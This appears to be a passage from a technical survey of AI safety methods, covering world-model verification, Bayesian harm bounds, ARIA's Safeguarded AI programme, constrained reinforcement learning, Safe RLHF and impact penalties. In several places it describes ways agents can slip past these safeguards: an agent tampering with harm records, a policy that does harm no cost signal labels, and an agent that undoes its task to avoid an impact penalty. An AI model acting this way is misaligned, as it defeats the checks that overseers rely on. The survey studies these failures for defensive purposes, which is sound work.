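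Level 5 can do without a model because some specifications don't need one. A ban on sending deletion requests concerns only the agent's output, so a program can enforce it in any world. The ban would have saved PocketOS's database, but it would also block every harmless deletion. To permit harmless deletions while blocking harmful ones, the verifier needs a model to predict outcomes.

### Risk, and uncertainty about the model

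Engineers can measure how often a brake fails. Nobody has a comparable figure for what a particular pedestrian will do next. Economists use the term "Knightian uncertainty" for cases like the pedestrian, where no one can justify a probability. The formal definition of a world model has room for both:

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

For each state in $S$ and action in $A$, the model $m$ returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation in $O$. The probabilities in each distribution represent measurable risk, while the set represents uncertainty that nobody can quantify. The verifier has to prove that the specification holds for every distribution in the set, as the robust shields do.

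Suppose a robot brakes whenever a person steps into its path, its brakes fail 1% of the time, and the probability of a collision must stay below 0.5% per trip. If the designer guesses that people step out on 10% of trips, the risk is 0.1% and the verifier approves the trip. If the model allows any probability of stepping out, the worst-case risk is 1% and the verifier rejects it.

The model may still be wrong in ways that its sets don't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1%, that is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000, and an agent working through a long task can easily make 1,000 tool calls. The correction also requires knowing $\epsilon$,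 which a designer who has left out a variable has no obvious way to estimate.

The proposal therefore adds protection outside the proof. A run-time monitor compares observations with the model's predictions, and a trusted backup system takes over when they disagree. The original shield has no such monitor, and the monitor catches only errors that show up before the damage is done. The operator can also verify the agent for a limited period and require a new proof before it continues.

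### Bounding harm when several theories fit the data

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how a verifier could bound the probability of harm without knowing which model of the world is right. It considers several models that fit the data equally well, one of which is true. The average of their estimates of harm can be lower than the true risk, but the highest estimate cannot be.

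In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the method weights them by Bayes' rule. A theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability, assigned before any data, times the probability of the observed data under that theory.

One of the paper's bounds assumes independent observations from a fixed source. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and estimated harm. After enough observations, this theory's estimate of harm is at least as high as the true one, but the theorem doesn't give the number needed. The independence assumption also fails for most agents, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

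The other bound drops that assumption. The verifier ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The kept theories form the set $I^{\alpha}$, and the bound is the highest estimate of harm among them:

$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^{\alpha}} P(H=1 \mid x, \tau_i)$$

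Here $H=1$ means that harm occurs, $x$ is the situation and the proposed action, and $\tau^*$ is the true theory. Both sides also depend on the data so far. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds at every step if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory. This works because the true theory probably stays in the set. The chance that its posterior ever drops below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$.

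An invented example has three theories and a limit of 10% on the probability of harm.

| Theory | Posterior | Estimated harm | Kept at α = 0.05 | Kept at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | yes | yes |
| B | 8% | 5% | yes | yes |
| C | 2% | 60% | no | yes |
| Resulting bound | | | 5%, allow | 60%, block |

Averaging the three theories gives 2.5%, so a verifier that uses the average would also allow the action. If C is true, only the verifier with $\alpha = 0.01$ correctly blocks the action. If C had a prior of 25%, a 95% guarantee would require $\alpha$ below 0.0125, so 0.01 would qualify but 0.05 would not.

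When Bengio and colleagues tested the guarantee in a toy world, the agent had to give up most of the reward to get it, even though the true theory was certain to be on the list. The test was a game with ten actions, in which a reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the episode. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 equally likely theories, and a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ near zero, the verifier rejected almost every action and the agent earned little, while with $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging over the theories.

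Both bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero. If every candidate leaves out whether the floor is wet, the true theory isn't among them. With independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the candidates that come closest to predicting the observations, and more data raises their probability even if they are badly wrong about a rare harm. Bengio and colleagues list deriving bounds from partial theories as an open problem. Such bounds might remove the need for one theory that is right about everything.

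Knowledge of hazards has a similar gap. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when someone records it. The two fit the data equally well until the recording fails, so no number of accurate records can show which is right. However, a small enough $\alpha$ probably keeps both theories in the set. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the verifier can block an agent's first attempt to tamper.

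### Objections and replies

Sceptics doubt that anyone can model the physical world accurately enough to support a strong proof of safety. Engineers can prove that a spacecraft's software is free of certain bugs, but this doesn't prove that the spacecraft will land. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that DNA synthesis machines make nothing dangerous. But whether a sequence is dangerous depends on its effects in a human body, and nobody can simulate a body, or measure its starting state, in enough detail to predict them.

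Supporters answer that a model can be sound without being exact. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if it cannot predict the temperature itself. For DNA, a verifier could reject any sequence that encodes a protein that might help a virus enter a human cell. This would block some useful gene therapies in order to avoid missing dangerous sequences. It would also check for only one of the ways a sequence can do harm.

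Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI could endanger humanity only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, which would require that accurate models of the world be possible. That may be true of a deliberate takeover, but it doesn't apply to accidents. The agent at PocketOS did its damage because it was wrong about the volume. More convincingly, they argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit so that other people can challenge them, although some strategies need far fewer assumptions than others.

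Other people's software is hard to model, even though software is the domain where proofs work best. Suppose an agent sends a request to another company's server. According to the documentation, the request is harmless, but it triggers a flaw in the server that nobody has reported. The agent may have done this by accident or may have found the flaw itself. A model based on the documentation doesn't include this outcome. A cautious model could assume that unverified software might do anything, but the verifier would then block almost every request.

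The practical answer is to remove the flaws. In a call for proposals on this, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026), a British public funder, argues that a proof can confine software to its specification and so eliminate whole classes of flaws, leaving defenders more time for the rest. This is worthwhile, but it abandons the original aim. Guaranteed Safe AI was meant to certify an agent's effects on everything around it, whereas this approach protects a particular piece of software against any agent and leaves unverified software exposed.

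Writing the specification is difficult too. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Supporters respond that a specification can rule out certain states, such as an overloaded power line, without defining human values. They concede that the approach doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do, or chatbots, because natural language is too open. They recommend it for areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Most agents in 2026 take their instructions in natural language, so this limitation matters a great deal for them.

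People also disagreed about whether AI would help soon enough. Sceptics expected it to speed up the writing of proofs but not the modelling, which they considered harder. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for ARIA's research programme of that name, Ammann expects fleets of AI agents to write proofs at a scale no human team could match. As they do, she writes, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The part that remains difficult is therefore the one the sceptics identified. They also objected that someone who receives a proof needs a reason to believe it describes the system in front of them, and Ammann treats this problem as unsolved.

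### ARIA's programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a programme with £59 million in funding, is the main attempt to put the proposal into practice. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. Its original aim, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other agents within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

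In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given £18 million to one organisation to develop the machine learning for this. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that ordinary commercial models were likely to acquire many of the needed abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, says the plan also changed because international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely.

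ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects that would have applied the method to physical systems. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

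ARIA has not reported a gatekeeper controlling a real system. The most developed application on its page concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. The team behind it interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the industry's processes, and is now working with companies on products. The best evidence that proofs can protect a real machine comes from an older programme, cited by Ammann, at DARPA, the US military's research agency. In that programme, software with formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. Those proofs covered the software and did not need a model of the world around the helicopter.

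### Whether protection needs a model at all

A well-known theorem seems to imply that a safety mechanism needs a model of the world. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is anything that keeps a system within desired limits, as a thermostat does with a room. By "model" they meant that each state of the system corresponds to one state of the regulator, though several system states may share the same one. Each room temperature, for example, corresponds to one heater setting.

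The good regulator theorem proves less than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two equally effective settings can be just as good without being a model in the theorem's sense. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) add in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that the proof depends on premises unlikely to hold in real settings.

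Virgo and colleagues prove a version that covers every good regulator, using a different idea of what a model is. Let $x$ be the state of the regulator and $y$ the state of its environment, and let $G$ be the set of acceptable pairs $(x, y)$. The regulator is good if there is a non-empty set $R$ inside $G$ that the combined system never leaves once it is in it. For each state of the regulator, define

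$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

An observer can treat $\psi(x)$ as the regulator's belief that the environment is in one of these states. By the theorem, the regulator is good, with this $R$, exactly when every state it believes possible is acceptable and its beliefs change consistently as it acts and receives signals. Every good regulator therefore has a model in the sense that an observer can interpret it as having one.

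That model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. Its "belief" is always the whole of $R$, so it never learns anything, but it still holds the door. At the other extreme, a detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that depend on every clue.

Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works without any information about what a volume contains, whether the agent is guessing or who authorised the request. It would have protected PocketOS if it had applied to the API. But whoever designed the delay had to know that customers sometimes delete the wrong volume and usually notice within two days. If a customer takes three days to notice, the delay doesn't help.

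## Constrained reinforcement learning with a cost signal

Unlike shields and Guaranteed Safe AI, constrained reinforcement learning doesn't need anyone to describe how the world behaves. The agent learns by trial and error to maximize a reward while keeping a cost under a limit. However, something has to register a cost whenever harm occurs, and the agent usually learns which actions are harmful by taking some of them.

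### Reward, cost and a limit

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which is an MDP with a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected sum of discounted rewards under policy $\pi$, and $J_c(\pi)$ the expected sum of discounted costs. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

The usual way to solve it is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. The price is a number $\lambda \ge 0$, called the multiplier, and the program works with the combined score

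$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training alternates between two steps. The program first improves the policy with $\lambda$ held fixed, so that each unit of cost cancels $\lambda$ units of reward. It then measures the policy's cost and updates the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises when the cost exceeds the limit, which increases the penalty for harm, and falls when the cost is below the limit, though never below zero. Neither step uses transition probabilities, because the program estimates both sums from what happened when the agent acted.

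Suppose policy A earns 10 at a cost of 4, policy B earns 6 at a cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 1. A alone breaks the limit, but the agent can earn more than B does by picking one of the two policies at random before each run. If it picks A with probability $p$, the expected cost is $4p$, so $p$ can be at most a quarter. The best mixture earns $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 6 = 7$. At the matching multiplier $\lambda$, the two policies score the same, so $10 - 4\lambda = 6$ and $\lambda = 1$. The multiplier is also the extra reward per unit increase in the limit. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 would let the agent use A 27.5% of the time and earn 7.1.

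The table shows how the program reaches this multiplier if it starts from zero with a step size of 0.1. Each score is the reward minus the multiplier times the cost, and the program uses A when the scores are equal.

| Round | Multiplier | Score of A | Score of B | Policy used | Cost | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | A | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 6 | A | 4 | 0.6 |
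| 3 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 6 | A | 4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 6 | A | 4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | B | 0 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 6 | B | 0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 6 | 6 | A | 4 | 1.3 |

From then on, the program repeats a cycle of three rounds of B and one of A, and the average cost is exactly 1. But if each unit of cost is a collision, it takes 16 collisions to raise the penalty enough for the agent to first try B.

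### Harm that nobody labelled

If we add a policy C that earns a reward of 12 and does harm that nobody labelled, the optimiser chooses it every time. Its recorded cost is zero, so it scores 12 whatever the multiplier is. Because zero is below the limit, the multiplier then falls to zero. The result looks excellent on paper, with the highest available reward and no recorded harm.

A limit can even push an agent towards unlabelled harm. Suppose C earns only 8. Without a limit, the agent would choose A for its reward of 10. With the limit, its best mixture uses A a quarter of the time and C the rest, for an average reward of 8.5. If C's true harm is greater than 4, the agent does more harm with the limit than without it.

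An unlabelled harm has a cost of zero by default, so missing labels tend to allow harmful behaviour, and they can't be detected from the recorded cost. The opposite mistake, assigning a cost to something harmless, can be detected as lost reward.

Training also builds the limit into the policy. After deployment, nothing checks the agent's actions unless the designer adds a separate gate, and there is no fallback. An agent might learn to avoid damaging production databases by training on practice servers where every volume has a clear name. Whether it also avoids damaging them on a server with cryptic names depends on how well the training generalises, and no cost signal corrects it until the damage is done.

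### Safety Gym and violations during training

The idea of a CMDP is decades old. In 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated environments in which robots have to complete tasks while respecting safety constraints. The release made CMDPs a common test problem for deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes 18 benchmark environments. Their layouts change at random before each episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

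Ray and colleagues argue for a limit on cost over the simpler approach of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward, because nobody can work out before training which penalty corresponds to a given level of safety. In the example above, a penalty of 0.9 per unit of cost makes A the best policy, but A breaks the limit. Raising the penalty to 1.1 makes B the best, but B gives up a unit of reward unnecessarily. The Lagrangian method finds the right penalty by itself, though it violates the limit while searching.

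The benchmark scores the finished policy and also records the average cost over all of training, since an agent that ends up safe may have done a lot of damage along the way. In the example, the average over the first ten rounds is 2, twice the limit. The researchers compared Lagrangian versions of two standard learning algorithms with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a more elaborate method that calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update. To their surprise, CPO did worse.

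A limit on average cost is weak because it treats a policy that does one unit of harm in every run the same as one that does none in 99 runs and 100 units in the hundredth. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions, such as a limit on the probability that the total cost exceeds some level, or on the average cost over the worst few percent of runs.

They also respond to the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. They argue that designers can learn cost functions from human data, just as with reward functions. They expect prohibitions to carry over between tasks better than goals do, because "do not strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building. This is a reasonable case for keeping the two functions separate, but it doesn't solve the problem of policy C, since a cost function learned from human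 data covers only the harms that people pointed out.

Violations during training have a second cause, besides the time it takes to find the right multiplier. Most of these methods use a critic, a neural network that predicts how much cost will follow from an action. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) show in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that critics tend to predict too little. When the cost is over the limit, training favours the actions with the lowest predicted cost, and some of those predictions are lowest only because they are wrong. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 5, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. The lower of the two predictions is 4 three times out of four, so the predicted cost of the chosen action averages 4.5.

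Gao and colleagues compared the critics' predictions with true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low, both for CPO and for a Lagrangian method designed to reduce overshoot. Their remedy stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to similar states. In four simulated running tasks, this kept the agent under its cost limit throughout training. Adding a constant to every prediction worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

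### Safe RLHF

Language models learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. A single score has to cover both usefulness and harm, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

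*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) was apparently the first paper to apply constrained reinforcement learning to this problem. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model and the harmlessness rankings trained a cost model.

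The cost model assigns a number $C(y,x)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It learns from rankings through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, which gives the probability that people judge $y$ more harmful than $y'$:

$$P(y \text{ more harmful than } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C(y,x) - C(y',x))}}$$

The formula depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 100 to every cost would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Rankings alone therefore cannot show where harm begins. The safe and unsafe marks set that boundary at zero, because training treats each mark as a comparison with an imaginary response that has a cost of zero. Harmful responses should then get positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

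Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce that. They instead limited the average cost, using the Lagrangian method. With a limit on the average, very harmless responses can offset a harmful one. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which is within a limit of zero.

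Researchers put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of this training, and human evaluators found it more helpful and less harmful afterwards. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses, and added those prompts to the training set. This is a practical way to look for unlabelled harm, but it finds only what the attackers think to try.

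The method is easier to apply to chatbots than to agents. The harm a chatbot does is mostly in the text itself, so a crowdworker can recognise it by reading. The responses generated in training go to crowdworkers rather than the public, so the model can produce harmful text without hurting anyone. A crowdworker could not judge the harm of a command like the deletion at PocketOS without knowing what the volume held, and an agent that ran the command on the live server to find out would destroy the data.

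Later work has mostly changed how training enforces the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and requires the limit to hold with high confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost during generation. All of them still rely on a cost model to identify harm. If the cost model gives a harmful response a cost of −1, that response counts as safe under a guarantee about average cost.

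### A bare failure signal

Several other methods are designed to reduce what people have to supply. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes only a signal that is 1 if the agent has failed catastrophically and 0 otherwise. Failures in its simulated tasks include a walking robot falling over and a robot arm toppling the block it is pushing.

They make up for the sparse signal by overestimating risk. A safety critic estimates the chance that an action will lead to failure, and its training pushes the estimates up for actions the current policy favours, relative to those already in the data. Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks the critic's estimate. If the estimate is too high, it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

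Across five tasks, this reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, at a similar level of reward. It cannot reduce failures to zero because, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues note, an agent with no other source of information has to fail a few times to learn what failure is. Even with the limit set to zero, the agent failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate. Failures dropped below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes. Those early failures may be acceptable for a robot that can be stood up again, but an agent that destroys a production database in its first failure cannot keep practising on it.

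### Labels between episodes

An agent can avoid those first failures if a person labels an action as unsafe before the agent has tried it. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) present SABRE, an algorithm that works this way. Between episodes, the person answers questions about whether certain actions would be safe in situations the agent has already seen, rather than blocking actions as they happen.

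SABRE starts with a set of candidate rules for what is safe and discards those that contradict the labels so far. The agent may take an action only if every remaining candidate allows it. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner has said that 20 centimetres per second is safe and 60 is not, and each candidate rule sets a maximum speed. Any maximum between 20 and 60 fits the labels, so the robot stays at 20 or below and asks about 40. Either answer halves the range of possible maximums. During training, the agent seeks out situations in which the candidates disagree, because labels are most informative there.

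Bennett and colleagues prove that the agent never takes an unsafe action, even during training. In a small test environment, it took none in 7,000 episodes and needed labels for about 0.2% of the state–action pairs it encountered. An ordinary agent in the same environment ended up with a similar reward but took many unsafe actions.

This approach relies on a good deal of prior knowledge instead of the experience of failure. The designer must know one policy that is always safe, such as standing still, so that the agent has something to do when it is unsure. The labels must be correct. The true safety rule must be among the candidates, a requirement that Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation. If every candidate leaves out a variable that matters, such as whether the floor is wet, the guarantee fails just as a shield's does.

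### Cost functions inferred from feedback

Judging every action separately is tedious, and people often find it easier to say whether a whole stretch of behaviour was acceptable. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask an evaluator to mark a stretch as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The program then has to infer which states were unsafe. It gives every state the label of its stretch, and treats a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones.

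It tends to err on the side of caution. Any stretch that contains an unsafe state is unsafe, so an unsafe state never gets a "safe" label. A safe state can be labelled unsafe if it often comes just before an unsafe one, like a bridge on the road to a dangerous junction. Chirra and colleagues prove that the inferred cost is never lower than the true cost if the feedback is accurate and covers every state. In 7 of 11 simulated environments, the agent reached about 80% of the performance of the best agent trained with the true costs.

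They also tested something close to Ray and colleagues' expectation that prohibitions carry over. They used a cost function learned with one simulated robot to train another with a different body, without collecting new feedback. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 40, the second robot's cost was 37.3, compared with 40.9 when it trained with the true costs.

An evaluator who watches what the agent did could object to a harm that no designer had listed, so this kind of feedback might catch policy C. The experiments don't show whether people would notice such a harm, because the feedback came from a script that used the true cost function. In the hardest environments, the script also had to evaluate single steps, which is the tedious work the method was meant to avoid.

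Agents can also learn costs from people's judgments of which of two runs was safer, together with a label marking each run as safe or unsafe. Safe RLHF uses these kinds of information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) also studies this approach, and finds that the standard Bradley–Terry model underestimates harm because it learns to rank runs correctly without learning how bad the worst ones are.

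Suppose nine runs each have a true cost of 10, one has a cost of 200, and the limit on the average is 20. The true average is 29, so the policy breaks the limit. A model that estimates the bad run at 50 and the other nine at 10 still ranks the runs correctly, but its average is 14, so the policy appears to meet the limit. Real costs are often skewed like this because one accident tends to lead to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to be in a dangerous place for some time.

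Li and colleagues' correction trains the model to place unsafe runs well above the boundary instead of just over it. A program adjusts the gap by checking whether the model predicts the right share of unsafe runs. The table gives results for Button, a simulated task with a cost limit of 40 in which a robot has to reach buttons without hitting obstacles.

| Source of the costs used in training | Reward | True cost |
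|---|---|---|
| True cost function | 9.0 | 38.3 |
| Standard preference model | 9.0 | 50.8 |
| Method of Chirra and colleagues | −2.0 | 4.3 |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 8.7 | 37.5 |

With the standard preference model, the agent's cost was about a quarter over the limit, although its estimated cost was within the limit. The method of Chirra and colleagues made the agent so cautious that it achieved nothing, a failure that is easy to notice. In a small test on a language model with a billion parameters, the corrected method had a win rate of 82.1% for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. Li and colleagues assume that people's judgments contain no errors, so we don't know how accurate the method would be with real evaluators.

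### Starting from a safe policy

If the designer already has a policy that is safe but not very good, the agent can use it as a fallback while it looks for a better one. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this called SOOPER. The safe policy can come from a simulator or from old records. The agent keeps a running total of its cost in each episode and forecasts how much more it would incur if it took its next action and then switched to the safe policy. It takes the action only if the total plus the forecast is below the limit.

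Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has used up 6. If the forecast for the next action is 3, the agent goes ahead. If it is 5, the safe policy takes over. The forecast comes from a model of the dynamics that the agent learns while acting, and it includes an added margin wherever the model is uncertain. With little data, the margin is large and the safe policy takes over early.

The method worked on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without touching them. Across five training runs, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout. The method also stayed within the limit every time in simulated tasks where the starting policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics.

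This is the strongest result on violations during training, and it relies on the most knowledge. The proof by Wendl and colleagues assumes that the starting policy is safe under every version of the dynamics the designer considers plausible. It also requires known bounds on how sharply the dynamics can change and a well-calibrated model, which the recovery-based shield of Goodall and Belardinelli also needs. The method therefore loses much of the original advantage of not needing a model. It still needs a cost signal, because the running total contains only recorded costs.

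### Constraints on a language model's activations

A language model has already learned a great deal about harm from the text it was trained on. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use that knowledge in place of a hand-written cost function. Their method, SaP, looks at the model's activations partway through its computation. A small added network turns them into a list of features $f$, and training finds a region of safe features with flat sides, defined by $K$ inequalities:

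$$\phi_k \cdot f \le \xi_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K$$

Each inequality is one constraint. Training needs only texts marked safe or unsafe, and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. As the model generates a response, the program checks whether the features lie inside the region. If they don't, it looks for the smallest change to the activations that brings them back in, and the model continues from there.

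The constraints specialised even though the labels contained no categories. One responded mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying. Chen and colleagues trained the region on the three most effective kinds of attack on each model and tested it on nine. Average attack success fell from 12.92% to 0.26% on Llama2-7B and from 27.57% to 11.81% on Qwen2-1.5B, while scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. An ordinary neural network classified Llama2's texts more accurately (97% against 91%), but steering with it protected the model less well. Accuracy on labelled examples is therefore a poor guide to how well a learned constraint will work.

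The method sometimes made models' output incoherent under attack, especially that of a third model, Ministral-8B. An incoherent answer presumably counts as a failed attack, so part of the improvement may come from garbled text rather than sensible refusals. Garbled output from an agent running commands could itself do damage.

The model's knowledge also limits what such constraints can detect. They can detect that a text concerns kidnapping because the model represents that topic internally. An agent that mistakes a production volume for a disposable one probably represents deleting it as routine, and in that case nothing in its activations would trigger the constraint.

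## Penalties for changing the world too much

A cost signal covers only the harms that somebody thought to label. Impact measures are meant to work without labels, by penalising an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. The theory is that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a large change that nobody asked for is probably bad.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, hoped that penalizing an AI for changing the world too much would make many otherwise unsafe goals safe, even if the AI were very powerful. One of their ideas was to describe the world with a huge number of variables and require the agent to leave their values almost unchanged. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange as examples. The choice of variables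 matters because every action rearranges a vast number of atoms. If impact were measured by displaced mass, and an agent had already unbalanced the Earth slightly, shifting the orbits of the planets over a billion years, then killing everyone would add almost nothing to its measured impact.

Most impact measures adjust the agent's reward in the same way:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

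Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state. The deviation $d$ measures how much the two states differ, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent loses for a given amount of change.

### Relative reachability and the choice of baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by what an action puts out of reach. An agent that breaks a vase can never return to a state in which the vase is whole. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

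$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With a discount factor $\gamma_r$ below 1, distant states count as less reachable. With $\gamma_r = 1$, all that matters is whether the agent can get there at all.

A simple penalty would be $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But breaking one vase already makes that impossible, so breaking 99 more costs nothing extra. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state in the set $S$:

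$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

A world with two vases, each whole or broken, has four states. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all four. Breaking one vase leaves two states within reach and gives a penalty of 0.5, while breaking both leaves one and gives a penalty of 0.75. The simple penalty is 1 in both cases.

The baseline is as important as the measure. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry diner. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt to avoid the penalty.

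The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. In another test, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent lifts the vase off, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing the results of a task in this way is called offsetting.

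The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized once for each change, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later. The comparison must include later effects, since putting a vase on a conveyor belt does no immediate damage. The program therefore simulates two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from that step on.

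In a third test, a box blocks the agent's path. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where the agent can never move it again, and a slightly longer one pushes it aside. Relative reachability gave these results:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the dish | good | good |
| Inaction | good | puts the vase back, in most versions | good |
| Stepwise inaction | good | good | good |

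These experiments gave the method more knowledge than it is supposed to need. A perfect model of the environment computed what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight values of the penalty weight in each test and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. They used this measure, which is a hazard label, for tuning rather than training.

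### Attainable utility preservation

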